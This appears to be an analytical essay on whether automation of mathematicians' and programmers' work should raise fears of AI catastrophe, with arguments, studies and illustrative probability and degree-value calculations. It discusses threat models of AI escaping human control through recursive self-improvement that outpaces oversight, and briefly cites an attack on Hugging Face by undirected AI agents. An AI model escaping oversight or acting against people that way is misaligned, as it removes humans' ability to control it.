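Many mathematicians have had the same shock and grieved for their field. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist who cried after OpenAI's October release: "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of Cornell University spoke of "enormous grief" but also felt exhilarated on some days.

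In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis describes himself as already "puzzled, worried, and sad" in April. He thinks the public wrongly believes mathematics is about producing theorems, when much of the hard work lies in finding the right concepts. If people who fund mathematics make this mistake, they may conclude that AI has made mathematicians unnecessary. He calls this an "existential threat", meaning a threat to mathematics, not to humanity. In *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto similarly sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost".

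The language of catastrophe can therefore mislead. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao described a "crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao wants mathematicians to ask why they do mathematics at all. Pagel calls her post an "existential crisis", and its subject is what it now means to be a human mathematician. A researcher who searched such articles for words like "existential" and "apocalypse" would find a lot of apparent existential dread, but much of it would be about the future of a profession.

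The fear spreads to other people's work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians may be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. Thompson expects that physicists, economists and writers may be the next to grieve, although he does not believe that hundreds of millions of jobs will disappear within five years. Mathematicians who see AI do their own job can easily infer that it will be able to do other people's, but their experience with proofs provides much less evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

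Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to adapt, arguing that mathematicians will still be needed to choose questions, explain results and teach. They think mathematicians are in a better position than many other intellectual workers, and they mention AI safety as a promising source of jobs. A mathematician may therefore move into AI safety for a job as well as out of fear.

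Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal at the same time as Tsimerman, told Understanding AI that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He said people would supply new theories, AI would handle technical details, and mathematicians would change their view of what counts as a detail. Jordan Ellenberg had described this habit in a 2014 book, writing that once a computer can do something, mathematicians stop calling it mathematics.

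This habit could explain why the same events alarm one expert and not another. A mathematician who reclassifies each task that AI masters as routine never has to face the possibility that AI can do the essential part of the job. Tsimerman thinks people keep making this mistake, first saying that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, then that it could win contests but would never do research. Deng could still be right that something will remain for people to do, but he spoke in July, before most of the year's largest results.

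Understanding AI's reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians that month and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. By October, the mood seems to have darkened. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk that Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, gave at the University of California, Berkeley, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He told about 150 people that they might be graduating into a profession that would not exist. The audience was angry, and many interrupted him with questions.

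### From one programmer's Monday to everyone's job

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published a widely read essay in February 2026 that begins with his own work. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a version adapted for *Fortune*, Shumer (2026) says he is no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find the app finished. By then, he says, the AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the AI and correcting it.

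Shumer then argues that what happened to technology workers is about to happen to people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and many other fields. Like Amodei, he thinks retraining won't protect them, because AI is a general substitute for cognitive work. He concludes that no job done on a computer is safe in the medium term, and that robots will eventually do physical work too.

He uses first-hand experience to support a much larger forecast: "I know this is real because it happened to me first." He also cites a prediction about entry-level office jobs from Amodei, who warns of both job loss and catastrophe, and adds that many people in the industry think it too conservative. The prediction and his own experience support each other. But the forecast his experience makes believable is about work. His advice in *Fortune* is to practise with AI, save money and avoid new debts, which makes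 sense only for someone who expects to need a living afterwards.

Shumer's tone may still have frightened people about more than their jobs. He opens by comparing the moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 changed everyone's life. In their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) object to this "doomsday-packaging". They say that a reference to a pandemic that killed millions is bound to cause fear, although Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone. They think he should have stressed that anyone with a smartphone can now build software.

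Other critics attack the evidence. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, calls the essay "weaponized hype" and complains that it gives no data on how reliable the latest systems are. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, points out that the evidence is almost entirely personal and that regulation, legal liability and slow purchasing decisions will delay AI's effects. According to Om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), Shumer also has a record of exaggeration. In 2024, he promoted an AI model as the world's best open-source model, but independent researchers could not reproduce the results, and he apologised.

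Pavón's objection matters more here than Marcus's. Tests can show how reliable a model is, and models have improved a great deal since February. But even if everything Shumer says about his Monday is true, it is evidence about programming, which is unusual because a computer can run a program to see whether it works. A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean, which is how mathematicians can trust a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read in full. Automatic checking makes it easier to train AI and to use its answers safely. No computer can check so easily whether a lawyer gave good advice or a manager handled a dispute well.

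Programmers and mathematicians may overestimate how fast AI will take over other fields, because theirs were among the easiest to automate. Someone who reasons from "AI took my job" to "AI could take over the world" extrapolates even further.

### An experiment with ChatGPT

Testimonies like these cannot show what people would have believed without the experience. An experiment by Haslberger and colleagues comes closer. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. Most people do similar tasks at work at least sometimes. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

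The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more worried about their jobs and more negative about AI. On average, it did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to technology within five years. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some uses of it.

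Watching AI help with office work for half an hour made the danger to humanity less believable, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Among people without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Yet people without degrees, like graduates, became less likely to see AI as a threat. In this group, one kind of job-loss fear rose while catastrophe fear seems to have fallen. This is some evidence against the idea that job-loss fear raises catastrophe fear, though the numbers are small and these people feared losing their job to a more skilled person, not a machine.

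Still, the experiment is a weak test of what happened to mathematicians three years later. In 2023, ChatGPT could tidy up an email, while the participant stayed in charge and took credit for the result. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people found it useful and did not consider that a tool making them more productive might eventually replace them. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so even the control group knew something about what it could do.

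People may find AI reassuring while it helps them but alarming once it outperforms them. Some accounts from 2026 fit this. One young mathematician in the MIT survey said that AI had sped up their research and let them concentrate on the big picture, but that it might overtake them at that too within a year or so. They were "much more pessimistic about the future". In Coda Story, Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, describes giving Claude a problem that had stumped him. Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes. He was relieved to escape a dead end, but also "disconcerted" by what it could do so quickly.

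An experiment could test this by showing one group of mathematicians an AI's solution to a problem they had failed to solve. A second group would see its solution to an equally hard problem from another field of mathematics. Both groups would learn that AI can do difficult mathematics, so if the first became more afraid of catastrophe than the second, personal experience would be the likely reason.

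### Does exposure to AI predict fear of catastrophe?

Surveys can cover far more people than an experiment with specialists, but they are harder to interpret. In Travis M.'s study for Clearer Thinking, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned about it. Haslberger and colleagues cite research in several countries in which workers who made more frequent use of computers and similar technology tended to be slightly less worried that technology threatened their jobs. Neither result suggests that familiarity with a technology by itself makes people afraid of it. But knowing about AI is different from losing work to it, and people who like technology probably choose to use it more.

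Comparing occupations would avoid some of this problem, because most people chose their occupation before anyone knew which ones AI would affect. If translators think catastrophe is more likely than plumbers of the same age, education and politics do, having their work automated may be part of the reason. The survey would also need to measure what people think AI can do. If translators and plumbers who agree about AI's abilities also give similar estimates of catastrophe, beliefs about those abilities would be enough to explain the overall difference between the two occupations.

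The most useful comparison within mathematics is between people with and without permanent jobs. Both work in a field where AI can prove theorems, but tenured professors have much less to fear from a cut in hiring. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that mathematicians early in their careers are generally more anxious about the future of the field. Job-loss fear may be contributing if they are also more afraid of catastrophe than tenured professors are, but it probably isn't if the two groups are equally afraid. Samuel Marks said in September that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried, which hints that job-loss fear isn't contributing, but senior employees also know more about the technology.

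### Who gets heard

The mathematicians who appear in the news are not typical. Harris complains in *Knowledge Collapse* that "boomers" and "doomers" dominate the discussion while the vast majority of mathematicians carry on as usual. He wrote this before the results of July and later, so fewer may be carrying on as usual now, but those who speak publicly probably still differ from the rest. A mathematician who believes that AI could kill everyone has a much stronger reason to contact a journalist than one who is merely curious about the new proofs. Tsimerman, for example, told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from his medal to direct people into AI safety.

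If people who fear a catastrophe are more willing to speak than those who don't, the public can get a false impression of how common that fear is. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 mathematicians fear a catastrophe, and half of them write or speak about AI in public, while only 2% of the other 950 do. The public would then hear from 25 mathematicians who fear a catastrophe and 19 who don't. More than half of the mathematicians speaking publicly would fear a catastrophe, although only 5% of all mathematicians do.

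It is also unclear whether the worry came before or after the automation. Some people who now point to solved theorems were probably already worried about AI and followed its progress in mathematics for that reason. Aaronson says he noticed the first signs a decade ago, when AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and that they grew stronger with language models, so for him September's results were the latest in a long series.

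Selection can also hide people who have become frightened. A graduate student who has begun to dread the future may avoid saying so to a supervisor who is about to write a job reference. The MIT survey was anonymous, which helps, but its respondents were still much more willing to talk about jobs and credit than about extinction. If Brandenberger and colleagues repeat it, they could add a question asking how likely respondents think a catastrophe is now and how likely they thought it was a year ago. The answers would show how many mathematicians changed their minds during the year that AI overtook them.

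## Does the automation of work give good reason to expect catastrophe?

When a programmer who has watched AI take over her work becomes more afraid of catastrophe, her added fear may be partly a reasonable inference. Three main arguments connect the automation of work to catastrophe. Together they suggest that automation is some evidence for catastrophe, though it should raise many people's estimates of the risk by only a few percentage points.

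### The argument from capability

AI could not take control from humanity without being very capable, and doing people's jobs is a sign of capability. The argument has four steps:

1. AI can now do most of the work in a demanding field, such as programming.
2. It could not do this without general abilities, such as planning and solving unfamiliar problems.
3. An AI takeover would require those abilities.
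4. A takeover is therefore more likely than it seemed before AI could do the work.

This reasoning should alarm some people much more than others. Someone who gave AI only a 25% chance of developing these abilities should quadruple her estimated chance of a takeover when she learns that it has them, perhaps from 1% to 4%. Someone who was already 80% sure should raise his by only a quarter, perhaps from 4% to 5%.

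The second step is doubtful, because AI can be excellent at work that a computer can check and much worse at work that needs judgment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long people take to do the tasks models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update in November that added more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that has automated programming may therefore lack the judgment to plan a takeover. But some dangerous skills, including hacking, are easy to check, because an attack either gets into a computer or fails.

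A more serious objection is that capability doesn't imply motive or opportunity. Most surgeons could kill their patients, but patients rightly don't infer that they will. To take over, an AI would need a goal that conflicts with human control, and access to things like money, computers or weapons. Its skill at translation or accounting is almost no evidence of its goals. The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence of how AI agents behave when nobody is directing them.

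Automation does, however, give AI more opportunity to cause harm. A company that wants AI to do its accounts has to give it access to them, and one that wants AI to maintain its software has to let it change the code. As people hand over more work, an AI with bad goals would have to break into fewer systems.

### The argument from automated AI research

AI research is also work, and automating it could have consequences that automating translation would not:

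1. AI is taking over much of the work of AI researchers.
2. This makes AI improve faster.
3. Better AI speeds up the research again, so the acceleration compounds.
4. People's ability to understand and control AI does not speed up as much.
5. AI could therefore escape human control before anyone knows how to prevent it.

People in the industry take this argument seriously. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors.

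The evidence for the first two steps became much stronger in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

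This was faster than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. AI progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so if better methods alone doubled the overall pace, researchers must have found them two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones,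 which brings her rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helps with many steps of the research while people still limit the overall pace.

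AI also seems to be much better at assisting researchers than at replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time on experiments, but their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The study tested only one technique, but inventing new techniques is the part of AI research that would matter most if AI were to improve itself without people.

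OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that prediction errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a LessWrong user, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of human research at once. Two broader measures of capability show no such break in trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), so the sevenfold figure probably overstates how much faster AI is becoming useful.

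Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an acceleration that coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with changes in how companies trained them.

The evidence as a whole supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, probably caused mainly by AI, though its size is uncertain. It is less clear whether the speed-up will compound. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic redacted that analysis, along with most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

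The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because faster progress is dangerous only if oversight falls behind. Safety researchers can use AI too, and companies can slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, even though they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

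There is reason to worry about the next few years, though, because AI improves fastest at tasks a computer can check, and much of oversight is not like that. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and designing such tests is the kind of work people need to oversee AI. If AI speeds up building models much more than testing them, testing will fall further behind.

This argument depends on whether AI can automate the work of a few thousand researchers. A translator who loses her clients to AI learns little about whether AI can do research, though a mathematician who loses work to it learns somewhat more.

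### The argument from lost leverage

In the third argument, job loss helps to cause the catastrophe:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers.
2. AI will come to do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people.
3. Governments and companies will then have much less reason to serve people, who will have lost the power to withhold their labour.
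4. People will lose their influence over these institutions and be unable to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such a loss of influence could happen even if no single advance in AI is transformative and no AI system turns hostile. Each company that replaces its staff and each government that relies on AI for advice could be making a sensible decision. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result an existential catastrophe. Everyone might survive, at least at first, but humanity would permanently lose control of its future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people who have lost their jobs cannot afford what they need to live.

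Drago and Laine (2025) focus on incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing AI with oil in countries whose governments earn so much from natural resources that they have little reason to invest in their citizens. A government that could tax AI companies, and needed no human workers, would have even less reason to pay for schools. The *Intelligence Curse* series predicts that freezes on entry-level hiring will come first, followed by layoffs at higher and higher levels. Drago was careful to say on the Limitless Podcast that powerful actors would lose their incentive to care about regular people, not that they were guaranteed to stop caring.

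People have sources of power besides work. Retired people do no paid work, but politicians compete for their votes. Norway has a lot of oil but still has a generous welfare state, probably partly because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Defenders of the argument can reply that retired people and Norwegians live in economies that still need millions of workers. No country has ever been able to do without its people's labour, so historical cases provide no direct test of the third step.

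A bigger problem for the argument is that the process is slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt it, because people who had lost their jobs could still vote to tax or restrict AI. But they would have to act before their votes stopped mattering, and a country that restricted AI might fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of power can be prevented, though they think this would take international coordination and major changes to society.

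Of the three arguments, this one gives people who fear job losses the most direct reason to fear catastrophe, but mainly if they fear losses across society. A translator who fears for her own job has little reason to expect disempowerment unless she thinks most other people will lose their jobs too, because one person's unemployment barely changes humanity's bargaining power.

### AI as a normal technology

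In the best-known opposing case, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption lags decades behind technical ability because institutions and regulators change slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

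They also distrust benchmarks. A model can pass a professional exam without being much use in the profession, and Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* describe a "big gap between models and products". METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automated tests. The test results alone would therefore overstate how much of the job AI had automated.

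Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and AI to divide the work between them, as radiologists and AI have done so far. They also reject the idea of superintelligence behind many catastrophe forecasts, calling it "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*.

Slow adoption would most weaken the argument from lost leverage, which requires AI to replace nearly everyone. It would weaken the argument from automated research much less, because AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have built it. Anthropic could speed up its research with a new model while most offices were still deciding whether to buy an older one. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI would still have to deal with slow institutions and human checks, and they want governments to strengthen those checks.

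*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong and one of several critical replies, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the view is correct. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the argument. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. Low unemployment in 2026 fits their view well, but the acceleration at Anthropic fits it less well.

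Anyone who expects strict bottlenecks to protect most jobs should also expect them to reduce the speed-up in AI research. If half of a lawyer's time goes on work that AI cannot do, and every case needs that work, then even instant and free help with the rest can only double the number of cases she handles. She will probably keep her job. The same limit would apply to an AI researcher who spends half her time writing code. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa infers from this, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that AI has more than doubled researchers' productivity. If so, the limit does not strictly hold at Anthropic. But a commenter on Kwa's post points out that some of the extra code may add little.

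### How far should one automated field move a forecast?

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect might be. A translator thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of automating translation if AGI is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with AGI and 1% without it, so her overall estimate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%.

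AI then automates translation. Among 1,000 hypothetical futures, AGI arrives in 300. AI automates translation in 240 of those 300 and in 210 of the other 700. She now knows that she is in one of the 450 futures with automated translation, and 240 of those (53%) contain AGI. Her estimated chance of catastrophe becomes 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 1%, or 5.8%.

Her AGI estimate has risen by 23 percentage points, but her catastrophe estimate has risen by only two. She still thinks people would probably avoid catastrophe even if AGI arrived, and unless automation changes her mind about that, it can't raise her catastrophe estimate above 10%. The table shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same.

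| Input changed | Catastrophe estimate before | Catastrophe estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Catastrophe with AGI: 50% | 15.7% | 27.1% |
| Catastrophe with AGI: 2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Automation without AGI: 10% | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| Automation without AGI: 60% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| AGI within ten years: 10% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| AGI within ten years: 80% | 8.2% | 9.2% |

The size of the change depends most on how dangerous she thinks AGI would be. If she puts the chance of catastrophe with AGI at 50%, the same news raises her estimate by more than 11 percentage points. Two people could therefore see AI take over the same job, reason equally well, and differ greatly in how frightened they become.

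Automation of a field is weak evidence about AGI if it would probably have happened without AGI. Computers can easily check programs and proofs, so programmers and mathematicians should learn less about AGI from their own experience than they might think. The automation of nursing or management would be stronger evidence because it would be more surprising without AGI.

The example treats automation only as a sign that AGI is coming, but under the argument from lost leverage, widespread automation would also be dangerous without AGI. To include that danger, suppose that the chance of catastrophe without AGI is 3% if AI automates translation and about 0.1% if it doesn't, which keeps the average at 1%. Her final estimate would then be 6.7%, still not far above 5.8%.

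### Counting the same automation twice

After AI automates translation, the translator hears an AI executive argue that AGI is close because AI can now translate novels. If she treats his statement as new evidence, as strong as the automation itself, she will raise her AGI estimate again, from 53% to 75%, and her catastrophe estimate from 5.8% to 7.8%. But she already knew that AI could translate novels, so she would be counting the same fact twice.

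His statement should change her mind only if he would be less likely to make it if AGI were far away. If he would say it either way, because he believes it or because it helps him sell software, she has learned nothing about AGI.

Executives and researchers at AI companies sometimes know things the public doesn't, including how well unreleased models perform. A warning based on private evidence deserves some weight, but the public usually can't tell how much of a forecast comes from such evidence and how much from results everyone has seen. Independent assessments therefore help, even when companies redact much of the evidence.

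The news in November 2026 made it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Cotra's calculation, Mowshowitz's essay and the article by Chan and Huamani all drew on the same METR assessment of Anthropic, so someone who read all three might wrongly think that several sources had independently confirmed the acceleration. Cotra added a useful argument about what the result implies, but no new measurement of how fast Anthropic was progressing. OpenAI's data are separate evidence, whatever explains them, because they come from another company.

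Reassuring evidence can mislead in the same way, because ten columnists who cite the same low unemployment rate give little more reason for calm than one columnist does.

### From catastrophe back to jobs

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe assume that AGI comes first, so someone who accepts one also has a reason to expect job losses. Suppose that a book about extinction, rather than the automation of her own field, persuades the translator to raise her AGI estimate from 30% to 60%. The book would give her more reason to change her mind about her job than about extinction. Her estimate of the chance that AI will automate translation should rise by 15 percentage points, from 45% to 60%, while her catastrophe estimate should rise by only 2.7 points, from 3.7% to 6.4%.

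The new belief about AGI causes both changes. In the argument from lost leverage, by contrast, the expected job losses are themselves a reason to expect catastrophe.

An AI catastrophe would not imply mass job losses if it came first. An AI company could automate its own research and build a superintelligence within months, while law firms and hospitals took years to adopt much weaker systems. If people then lost control of the superintelligence, most of them would still have jobs when it happened. Someone who expects fast research and slow adoption can therefore fear a catastrophe without fearing for their job. Some of the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence but not mass unemployment may have reasoned similarly.

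## Why do short timelines make a career feel pointless?

Training for a career takes time and money, and most of the reward comes over the following decades. A person who expects AGI within a few years has reason to doubt that the reward will arrive, because AI might take over the work or a catastrophe might kill everyone. Both fears can therefore affect the decision to train, even if neither makes the other worse.

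### What a degree is worth under each risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a degree costs $100,000 and adds $15,000 a year to a graduate's pay from year 5 to year 44. Suppose also that we discount future pay by 3% a year, because money in hand can earn interest. With no risk from AI, the extra pay is worth about $308,000 today.

Let a be the yearly chance that automation permanently ends the extra pay, and c the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything. If the two risks are independent, the extra pay is worth

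V = Σ 15,000 × [(1 − a)(1 − c) / 1.03]^t, summed from t = 5 to t = 44

The $15,000 due in year 20 is worth about $8,300 today if it is certain to arrive. If a is 4% and c is 3%, the chance that neither event has happened by then is about 24%, and the payment is worth only about $2,000 today.

| Yearly risk | Value of the extra pay | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $308,000 | +$208,000 |
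| Automation, 4% | $146,000 | +$46,000 |
| Catastrophe, 3% | $173,000 | +$73,000 |
| Both | $93,000 | −$7,000 |

A student with only one of these fears should still enrol, at least for the money. A student with both should not.

This happens even though each risk makes the other matter less. The risk of catastrophe lowers the degree's value by $135,000 on its own, but by only $53,000 when automation already threatens the extra pay, because a career can end only once. Together, the two risks are just enough to push the degree's value below its cost.

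The result depends heavily on the inputs. A 3% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to 60% over 30 years, three times the top of Hinton's 10–20% range. If the yearly chance added up to only 20% over that period, the degree would still pay off, with a value of about $130,000 even with the automation risk. Automation alone can make the degree lose money if its yearly chance is above about 6.4%, which is close to an even chance within ten years. Some colleges charge so much that AI hardly matters. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) quotes an education executive who counts 16 colleges with a list price above $100,000 a year. Four years at that price would cost more than the $308,000 the degree is worth with no AI risk.

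### How the timeline changes the answer

With no other risk, the degree in the example pays for itself if the extra pay lasts until year 13. A forecast of AGI in 2050 leaves plenty of time for that, but a forecast of 2029 leaves almost none.

The next table assumes that the student starts now, that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and that its arrival immediately ends the extra pay.

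| Even chance of AGI by | Yearly chance | Value of the extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20.6% | $18,000 |
| 2038 | 5.6% | $112,000 |
| 2050 | 2.8% | $178,000 |

The 2050 date is the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave the 2038 date in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord was forecasting "transformative" AI, which would be capable of taking over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. With his median date, the degree is barely worthwhile. In the 2029 case, there is about a two-in-three chance that AGI arrives before the degree starts to raise the graduate's pay.

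These figures don't include a separate risk of catastrophe. If only AGI can cause a catastrophe, and AGI ends the extra pay anyway, then whether AGI also kills everyone doesn't change the value of the degree. A student who adds a 3% risk of catastrophe to a 4% risk of automation may be counting one event twice. The separate risk matters more if employers adopt AI slowly, because a graduate could then still be doing well at work when the catastrophe happened.

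### Should the student act on the calculation?

The $15,000 is the difference between a career with a degree and one without, and automation could affect either. If AI took the jobs of people without degrees first, a degree might become more valuable. Suppose half of the automation risk would leave the graduate's advantage intact, so a falls from 4% to 2%. The degree is then worth $125,000, even with the 3% risk of catastrophe. *Employers' Confidence in Higher Education Undaunted by AI* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that nearly half of the employers in a Gallup survey expect AI to make degrees more important within five years. Students were divided in a SurveyMonkey (2026) poll from the third quarter of 2026, with 33% saying AI had made college less worthwhile and 30% saying it had made college more worthwhile.

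A student who skips university because the world may end must also decide what to do with the $100,000. In the first table, she gets its full value whatever happens. But if she invests it at 3% and spends it evenly over the same 40 years, at about $4,900 a year, a catastrophe would cut short this spending too. With a 3% yearly risk, the money is worth only about $56,000 to her, compared with $93,000 for the degree, so she should enrol after all. Student loans have a similar effect, since she would repay them only if she survives.

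The argument for skipping university is stronger for a student who would immediately spend the money and time on something she loves. If she thinks she may have ten years left, she has a good reason not to spend four of them on a course she hates. A student who enjoys university has less reason to skip it, because she gets part of the reward while she is there.

Although this calculation makes enrolling a slightly bad investment, finishing is a very good one for a student with one year left. That year costs $25,000 and would bring extra pay worth about $126,000 after accounting for both risks.

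Forecasts can also be wrong. If the student thinks both risks might be imaginary, she should still enrol unless she is about 97% sure of the gloomy case, because she loses little by enrolling if that case is right and gains a lot if it is wrong. If her gloomy case is an even chance of AGI by 2029, the threshold falls to about 72%. Few forecasters are that confident, although some people who talk about short timelines sound as if they are.

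She can also change her mind later. Prior reports that Shaan Patel, who founded a test-preparation company, argues that parents who save for college keep their child's options open until the child can choose. A student can similarly enrol for a year, watch what AI does, and then decide whether to pay for another.

### Why it can feel worse than the numbers

*ai anxiety core*, from The Up and Up, a newsletter about Gen Z, asked young readers in April 2026 what older people fail to understand about their experience of AI. One reader feared "not having time to work in a meaningful career". High school and college students on a call with the newsletter spoke of the "death of the dream job".

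The first remark could express either fear. AI might take the career, or there might be no time for anyone to have one.

Much early training is tedious, and people put up with it because of what it leads to. A law student who memorises cases to become a judge has little reason to continue if she stops believing there will be human judges. But the third of workers in Jacobs's survey who valued their work mainly for its own sake still have a reason to do it now, though a short timeline may make it sadder.

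None of this affects people who do not believe the timeline, and Menon and Zhang's forecasts changed few minds.

### People who left university or stopped saving

Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* retells a *Forbes* report about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI would cause human extinction. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said. She thought extinction would follow in a large majority of scenarios, a far higher risk than in the example. On her estimate, even the last year of a degree could look like a poor use of time.

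Other students were leaving university at about the same time to join AI start-ups, according to Futurism. They saw AI as an opportunity, so a count of students who dropped out "because of AI" would mix the two groups.

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in *The Atlantic*, covered people who had stopped saving for retirement because of AI. A 34-year-old reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter had gone less far, writing that retirement saving was "slowly going down in the list of priorities". He expected AGI either to destroy humanity or to change society fundamentally and make people much better off, so he did not expect to need a pension.

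His two outcomes leave out what people who fear job loss worry about most, which is that AI takes their jobs and nobody shares the gains with them. Savings would then be even more valuable than they are now. So fear of job loss is a reason to save more, while fear of catastrophe is a reason to spend now.

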